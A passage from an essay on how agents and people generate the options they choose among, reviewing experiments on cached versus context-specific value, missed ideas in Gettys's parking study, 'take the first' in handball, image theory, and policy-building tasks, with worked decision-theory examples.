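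An agent could apply Caplin and colleagues' cutoff to policies only after giving each policy a prior probability of being good. The cutoff doesn't help if the agent has no idea which policies are better. Suppose exactly one of 16 policies is good, each is equally likely to be good, and the payoff is the same as in the case of the three friends. The agent then excludes none and chooses the good one about 12% of the time. With the 4.3 billion policies for five yes-or-no observations, its chance is practically zero. To do better, it needs some prior reason to favour certain policies, or to search among certain kinds of policy.

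Manzini and Mariotti's noticing probability carries over more easily. It has the same role as *g*, the probability that the agent facing Omega thinks of borrowing. But in the LessWrong wiki's coin example, where mismatched answers earn nothing, their assumption that a new best option always makes the agent better off can fail even if the new option distracts the agent from nothing. Suppose "always $10" always comes to mind, and "always $20" comes to mind with probability γ after each result, independently. The agent expects

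20γ² + 10(1 − γ)² dollars.

If γ is 0, the agent gets $10. If γ is 0.5, it expects only $7.50, because half the time its two answers don't match. Sometimes thinking of the better policy benefits the agent only if γ is above two thirds. A model that treats each act of noticing as independent leaves out agents that think of "always $20" either after both results or after neither.

Attention filters suggest a way to find out whether an agent rejected a policy or never thought of it. An observer can't remove a policy that isn't on the agent's list, but can mention it and see whether the choice changes. If the agent with $20 in its wallet refuses Omega, then pays once someone mentions its friend, the refusal didn't show that it preferred refusing to borrowing from the friend and paying. The test can mislead, because the agent may take the mention as advice or think of further options because of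 it. It also works only for policies the observer has already thought of.

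## Experiments on how people come up with options

In some economic models, shoppers overlook products that are already on the shelf, but someone deciding what to cook for dinner has to think of the dishes first. Psychologists study how people come up with such options by asking open questions and recording the ideas that occur to them. Identifying the ideas people miss is harder, and how well a study does this limits what it can show about missed options.

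### Past value and present value

Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2021), in *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, ran nine experiments on what makes an option come to mind. They distinguish two values an act can have for a person. Its *cached value* is the stored average of its past results, which is quick to use but ignores present circumstances, such as tonight's dinner guest being a vegetarian. Its *context-specific value* accounts for those circumstances, but the person has to work out what the act would lead to now, which takes effort. Morris and colleagues propose that people use cached values to call a few candidates to mind, and then work out context-specific values for only those few.

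The two values usually agree, so an experiment needs a situation in which they differ. In the first study, 185 people imagined that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, had seeds or needed a lot of chewing. They had 30 seconds to choose something to cook for dinner. They then listed every food that had come to mind, including any they had rejected at once, and rated each from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it in general and for how well it suited the situation. The correlation between the two ratings was only 0.07.

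Of the foods that came to mind, 66% were above the midpoint for general liking and 13% were below it. For suitability, the figures were 49% and 33%, so a third of the foods were poorly suited to someone with a sore mouth. But of the foods people chose, 85% were above the midpoint for suitability and 3% were below it. In a statistical model with both ratings, general liking had about three times as much influence as suitability on what came to mind (standardised coefficients of 0.47 and 0.16). Suitability strongly predicted which food people then chose from their own list, while general liking had no clear influence.

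The pattern was similar when 90 people chose a meal for a friend with such restrictions. Because people tend to eat what they like, they may simply think of foods they eat often. In a test of this explanation, another 105 people rated how often they ate each food. Liking still had the largest influence on what came to mind (0.34, against 0.12 for frequency and 0.10 for suitability).

Nobody knows which other foods these participants could have thought of, so Morris and colleagues had to make assumptions about those foods. If people know more dishes they like than dishes they dislike, their lists will contain mostly liked dishes even if liking has no influence on what comes to mind.

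Three experiments avoid this problem by using the months of the year, because there are only twelve. Each month received a random value from 1 to 12 points. Participants learned the values over 132 trials, in which they chose between two months and collected points. The researchers then asked them to name a month whose third letter is late in the alphabet, and paid more for better answers. The best answer is May. The researchers stressed that the old points had nothing to do with the new task.

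The old points still affected which months came to mind. In the first of these experiments, the odds that people thought of a 12-point month were about 40% higher than for a 1-point month. In the other two, they were about 26% and 41% higher. The months were given their values at random, so the training must have caused this difference. But the effect is small, and it only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance in each experiment. When people chose among the months that had come to mind, they went by the third letter, and the old values had no detectable effect.

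People were also somewhat more likely to think of the very worst months than of those just above them, so being extreme seems to help an option come to mind. The best months may therefore have come to mind only because 12 is far from zero. To test this, a seventh experiment with 1,787 people had half of them learn values from −1 to −12. If only distance from zero mattered, this half should have thought more of the months that lost the most. Instead, the researchers could detect no effect of past value in either direction among people who learned losses, but found a clear effect among people who learned gains. Morris and colleagues suggest that the effects of being good and being extreme may cancel out when every value is negative, or that only gains affect what comes to mind. Averaged over both groups, high value still helped, which counts against the idea that distance from zero explains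 everything, though the evidence is much stronger for gains than for losses.

In the last two experiments, some participants had to come up with bad options. Some of the 387 people in the eighth study named the dinner they would most want someone to cook for them, and others named the one they would least want. Liked foods were over six times as likely to come to mind during the search for a bad dinner as disliked foods were during the search for a good one. The experiment on months found a weaker asymmetry in the same direction, which Morris and colleagues call preliminary because only one of their two rounds of data was significant on its own. If value were just a label to search by, as a car buyer might search by price, people should find low values as easy to search for as high ones.

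All nine experiments rely on what people remembered thinking. The researchers chose this over having people think aloud because thinking aloud might have changed the decision. In a pilot study, people reported more options when they had more time. The researchers analysed data from 3,972 of the 5,725 people they recruited. Most of the exclusions were in the month experiments, but the researchers set the rules for exclusion before analysing the data.

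### How many good ideas people miss

Unlike the twelve months, the answers to a practical problem have no complete list. In the early 1980s, a laboratory at the University of Oklahoma pooled many people's ideas as a substitute. *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes* (Gettys, 1983) describes the main task, in which students acted as representatives on a committee dealing with the university's parking shortage. They wrote down every idea they had, with no time limit. The researchers sorted the ideas into broad strategies and variations on them, and had people score how good each was.

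The typical student wrote down 11.2 actions, about 2.5 of which scored above 45 on a scale where the best idea scored 100. The pooled list had 25 actions that scored above 45. The best idea, improving the trolley and local transit services, was listed by 7% of students. Some 63% listed building a high-rise car park, which scored 77.5, but the student newspaper was giving that idea a lot of publicity. Each of the other eight ideas in the top ten was listed by at most 10% of students.

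How much this matters depends on whether the ideas can be combined. If the committee can adopt only one, a student who has thought of the car park loses 22.5 points by missing the best idea, no matter how many others they also missed. But a university can improve its trolleys, run shuttles from outlying car parks and cut permit prices for car-poolers all at once, so each missing idea can make the overall plan worse.

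Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the short lists. Students who could earn up to $1 for each good idea scored about the same as unpaid students, and those paid 50 cents for every idea, good or bad, did only somewhat better. *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation*, a report from the same research programme, notes that several studies replicated the basic result.

When they had finished, students estimated that they had missed about three good ideas, but they had missed over twenty. Gettys suggests that people judge how many ideas are left by searching the same memory that failed to supply them. This is a problem for any rule about when to stop looking for options, because an agent that estimates the value of thinking for another hour will stop too early if it assumes there are no ideas beyond those it can retrieve.

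Graduate students found an average of 5.0 of the six broad strategies for housing a friend who had no money, while undergraduates found 3.2. The graduate students weren't experts on that problem, but they scored nearly twice as high on a test that asks for unusual uses of household objects, such as a coat hanger. Scores on this test correlated with performance on the problem at between 0.4 and 0.5. Age is unlikely to explain the gap, because it was unrelated to performance in an earlier, larger sample.

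Two people who talked about the parking problem did no better than one person alone, and did worse than two people who worked separately and then had their lists merged. Pairs who saw each other's ideas on a computer without talking produced 41% more actions than the merged lists contained, but about two thirds of the extra actions were minor elaborations of the other person's ideas.

Hearing someone else's idea first can also narrow the search. Gettys asked people to guess what an unknown place might be from three clues: most visitors stay only briefly, it has unusual smells, and it opens only during business hours. People who first heard the suggestion "bakery" tended to think of restaurants and flower shops, while those who first heard "dump" tended to think of chemical plants and public toilets. Some participants had to find a place that fitted the clues "for another reason", and the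 bias nearly vanished among those who managed it. The participants were guessing facts, not generating options for action, but the same remedy might help someone who keeps coming up with variations on their first plan.

### Taking the first idea

Studies of ball games appear to favour short lists of options, whereas Gettys's results make longer ones look desirable. In these experiments, players see an attacking situation, imagine that they have the ball, and name moves they could make. Joseph Johnson and Markus Raab tested handball players in *Take The First* (2003) and found that strategies which produced fewer options led to better and more consistent decisions. According to Buszard and colleagues, in *Examining the influence of acute instructional approaches* (2013), 60% of participants in the handball studies chose the first option they had thought of. Johnson and Raab argue that experience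 makes good options come to mind early in familiar situations, so a player can take the first one and stop.

Del Missier, Visentini and Mäntylä (2015), in *Option generation in decision making*, contrast this "less is more" result with research suggesting that quantity breeds quality. Both findings can be true, partly because they often concern different measures. If a player's ideas are worth 8, 6 and 4 in the order they occur, the average falls from 8 to 6 as the list grows, but the best idea is still worth 8. More ideas can still make the choice worse if the player sometimes picks wrongly. A player who considers the first two ideas and picks the second a fifth of the time gets 7.6 on average instead of 8.

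The number of options a player thinks of may also be a result of skill. A good player may think of fewer moves because the first is so often right, in which case a poor player would gain nothing by stopping at one. *When to blink and when to think* fits this explanation. Among 54 handball players, those who preferred to decide by intuition chose faster and better, and experts were more intuitive than the others. Raab and Johnson (2007), in *Expertise-Based Differences in Search and Option-Generation Strategies*, followed handball players of different skill levels for two years and tracked their eye movements. *Do the best players "take-the-first"?* compared 86 expert young footballers with 83 near-experts.

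Comparing players who differ in skill or style can't show that having fewer ideas causes better choices. A time limit comes closer to testing this, because the experimenter imposes it. *A developmental perspective on option generation and selection* followed two age groups of children over repeated rounds of testing. Their better options came earlier, and a time limit led them to generate fewer but better options.

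Other results are less consistent. In *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, Medvegy, Raab and colleagues (2022) asked chess players for a quick move, then further candidate moves, and then a final choice. The weaker players were more vulnerable in tactical positions. *Does Playing Experience Improve Coaching?* found that football players and coaches differed in how many options they generated. It found no detectable difference in the quality of their first or final choices, but it had too few participants to detect a modest one.

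The handball and parking results conflict less than they seem to. A handball player has only seconds to act, but the first idea draws on experience of thousands of similar attacks. A student with no experience of campus planning has much less reason to trust the first idea, and has unlimited time to look for others.

### Discarding options before comparing them

*Image theory*, developed by the psychologist Lee Roy Beach and his colleagues, holds that people screen the options that come to mind, rejecting those that clash with their principles, goals or plans, before comparing the rest. In experiments on choosing among jobs, people rejected a job once it violated enough of their requirements, and its good points had little effect at that stage.

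Screening of this kind can reject the best option. Suppose one job would bring 10 units of satisfaction through interesting work but breaks four minor requirements, each worth 1 unit, while a dull job would bring 3 units and breaks none. The interesting job is better, by 6 units to 3, but someone who rejects any job that breaks more than three requirements will rule it out before comparing the two. Bratman's filter carries a similar risk, but it checks only whether an option fits existing plans, while screening in image theory also checks whether it fits the person's values.

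Experiments of this kind give participants the options, so they can show how people eliminate options but not how they come up with them. In the dinner study by Morris and colleagues, participants also reported the ideas they had rejected. A third of the foods that came to mind suited the situation badly, but almost none of the chosen foods did. People therefore seem to rely on rejecting bad ideas after having them, and not just on keeping them from coming to mind.

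### Building a plan from parts

In *Generating policy alternatives for decision making*, Hämäläinen, Lahtinen and Virtanen (2024) asked people to combine several measures into a policy, whereas the dinner, parking and handball problems each call for a single act. Their 429 participants, mostly students, had to choose eight of fifteen measures for reducing carbon emissions, such as wind power, forest storage or less driving. Each measure had the same effect on emissions, and there was no correct answer. Every participant used two methods in random order, adding eight measures to an empty basket in one and removing seven from the full set in the other. They could change their choices along the way.

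Only 35% ended up with the same basket both times, though the two baskets usually had about seven of their eight measures in common. The second basket might have differed because people had learned something from making the first. Hämäläinen and colleagues therefore also compared the first baskets of the two groups:

| | Started by adding | Started by removing |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 194 | 235 |
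| Chose transport conservation | 63% | 48% |
| Average time | 210 seconds | 250 seconds |
| Difficulty (1 very easy, 5 very hard) | 2.05 | 3.02 |

Transport conservation was the only one of the fifteen measures with a clear difference. Its p-value (below 0.002) is low enough to remain significant after a strict correction for the added risk of a false positive across fifteen comparisons. The method therefore seems to affect what people choose, though not by much.

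Hämäläinen and colleagues suggest that removing measures may make people consider the whole set and how its parts work together, while adding them may encourage short-sighted choices. The longer time is consistent with this, but it could also be that examining fifteen measures takes longer than stopping after finding eight good ones. Since there was no correct answer, the experiment can't show which method produced better baskets.

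Participants' comments suggest how they chose. Some picked the measures they knew best or found easiest to understand. This may be why carbon capture and storage methods, which are hard for non-experts to follow, were the least popular. Others looked for measures that would reinforce each other, or first removed any with an obvious flaw, much as image theory describes.

Hämäläinen and colleagues call a basket a policy, but in the terms used here it is a plan, because it doesn't specify what to do if, for instance, wind power turns out to be too expensive. Participants didn't have to think of the measures themselves, because all fifteen were on the screen, but they probably never considered most of the 6,435 possible baskets of eight.

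### Decisions in organisations

Field studies look at decisions for which no experimenter supplied the materials. Paul Nutt, a management researcher, studied several hundred decisions in organisations, largely by interviewing the executives involved. He reported that about half the decisions failed and that managers often committed early to the first idea that came along.

Interviews after the event can't settle whether managers should search for more options. Executives who know that a decision failed may remember the search as less thorough than it was. Managers may also search least when they are under pressure, and pressure can cause failure in other ways. Suppose half of all decisions are emergencies, which fail 60% of the time however many options the managers consider, and the rest fail 40% of the time. If managers consider several options in 20% of emergencies and 80% of other cases,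 decisions with several options will fail 44% of the time and decisions with one will fail 56% of the time, a difference of 12 percentage points even though searching has no effect.

*Studying the generation of alternatives in public policy making processes* examined two real planning decisions in Italy and found that new alternatives appeared mainly because someone was dissatisfied with the solutions already proposed or because a changed constraint made something new possible. Dissatisfaction also makes Simon's agent look further. Two cases can't show how often new alternatives arise in these ways, or how many good ones never appeared because everyone was fairly satisfied.

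### Culture and social roles

An option that is new to one person has often already occurred to someone else. Smaldino and Richerson (2012), in *The Origins of Options*, argue that models of search explain when to keep looking but assume that the searcher knows where to look. In their example, someone entering a restaurant could sing, nap on the floor or punch the waiter, but normally thinks only of finding a table. Robbing the restaurant isn't an option for someone who has never learned to use a pistol, and most people who have learned don't think of it because they are committed to obeying the law. If the waiter has just stolen a customer's girlfriend, punching him becomes an option, whether or not the customer chooses it.

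On their account, the options that come to mind depend on a person's surroundings, memory and personality, and on cultural norms and the people they learn from. Their paper proposes this hypothesis but doesn't test it. The parking study offers some support, since 63% of students thought of the idea in the student newspaper, a car park, and only 7% thought of a better one. But a car park may simply be an obvious idea, and nobody compared these students with others who hadn't seen the newspaper.

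In one of Gettys's experiments, participants imagined being the French government, guerrillas who had seized a French embassy, or the hostages inside. They all listed what the government might do, and their role made little or no difference. This is only weak evidence against Smaldino and Richerson, because playing a diplomat in an experiment doesn't give someone the ideas a diplomat picks up over a career.

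### Whether past value is a good guide

If the dinner and month experiments are right, people are more likely to think of options that have worked before. The researchers designed those tasks so that past value would be useless, which makes the habit look foolish. Morris and colleagues used simulations to test how it performs when past value is informative. An agent chooses among 1,000 acts. Working out an act's current value takes 1 unit of time, performing an act takes 25, and looking up past values takes none. The agent has 1,025 units, enough to evaluate every act and perform one, or to perform 41 without evaluating any.

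The table uses the same assumptions and gives approximate results for a correlation of 0.5 between past and present value. Values are in standard deviations above an average act.

| Acts the agent evaluates | Value of each choice | Number of choices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (it takes the best by past value) | 1.6 | 41 | 66 |
| the 5 best by past value | 2.4 | 34 | 83 |
| 5 at random | 1.2 | 34 | 40 |
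| all 1,000 | 3.2 | 1 | 3 |

In the simulations with 1,000 acts and an imperfect correlation, the best number of acts to evaluate was between 2 and 12, and choosing them by past value was far better than choosing them at random. Past value is therefore a sound shortcut for repeated decisions in a fairly stable world. It was nearly useless in the dental study, but most people still ended up with something they thought suitable because they evaluated their ideas before choosing.

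But the simulations leave out much of what makes generating options hard. Every act already has an accurate past value, so the agent never has to invent a new act. Morris and colleagues also say they aren't modelling once-in-a-lifetime decisions, such as where to go to college. An agent facing Omega has to invent options for a one-off decision. Giving $100 to strangers who ask for it has presumably never paid off, so refusing will come to mind easily and borrowing money to pay probably won't.

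None of these experiments asked people for a rule that covers several situations, so any conclusion about policies is an extrapolation. A natural guess is that people build policies from acts that have each worked well. This would do little harm in the umbrella problem. An agent that thought only of leaving the umbrella at home, the act with the better record, would still get 70 of the 77 available, and one that thought of both acts could find the best policy.

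The guess turns out badly in the LessWrong wiki's coin example, where the agent gets the amount it names, $10 or $20, only if its answers for heads and tails match. Suppose the agent has played many times, choosing its answers to heads and tails independently and answering "$20" a tenth of the time and "$10" otherwise. An answer of "$20" has then earned $2 on average, because the agent would usually have answered "$10" to the other result. An answer of "$10" has earned $9. An agent that builds its candidate policies from acts with good records will think of "always $10" and miss "always $20", which is worth twice as much. More experience of the same kind won't help, because both averages are already correct. The agent could instead store a value for each whole policy, but it would have to try "always $20" before it had any record of how well that policy does.
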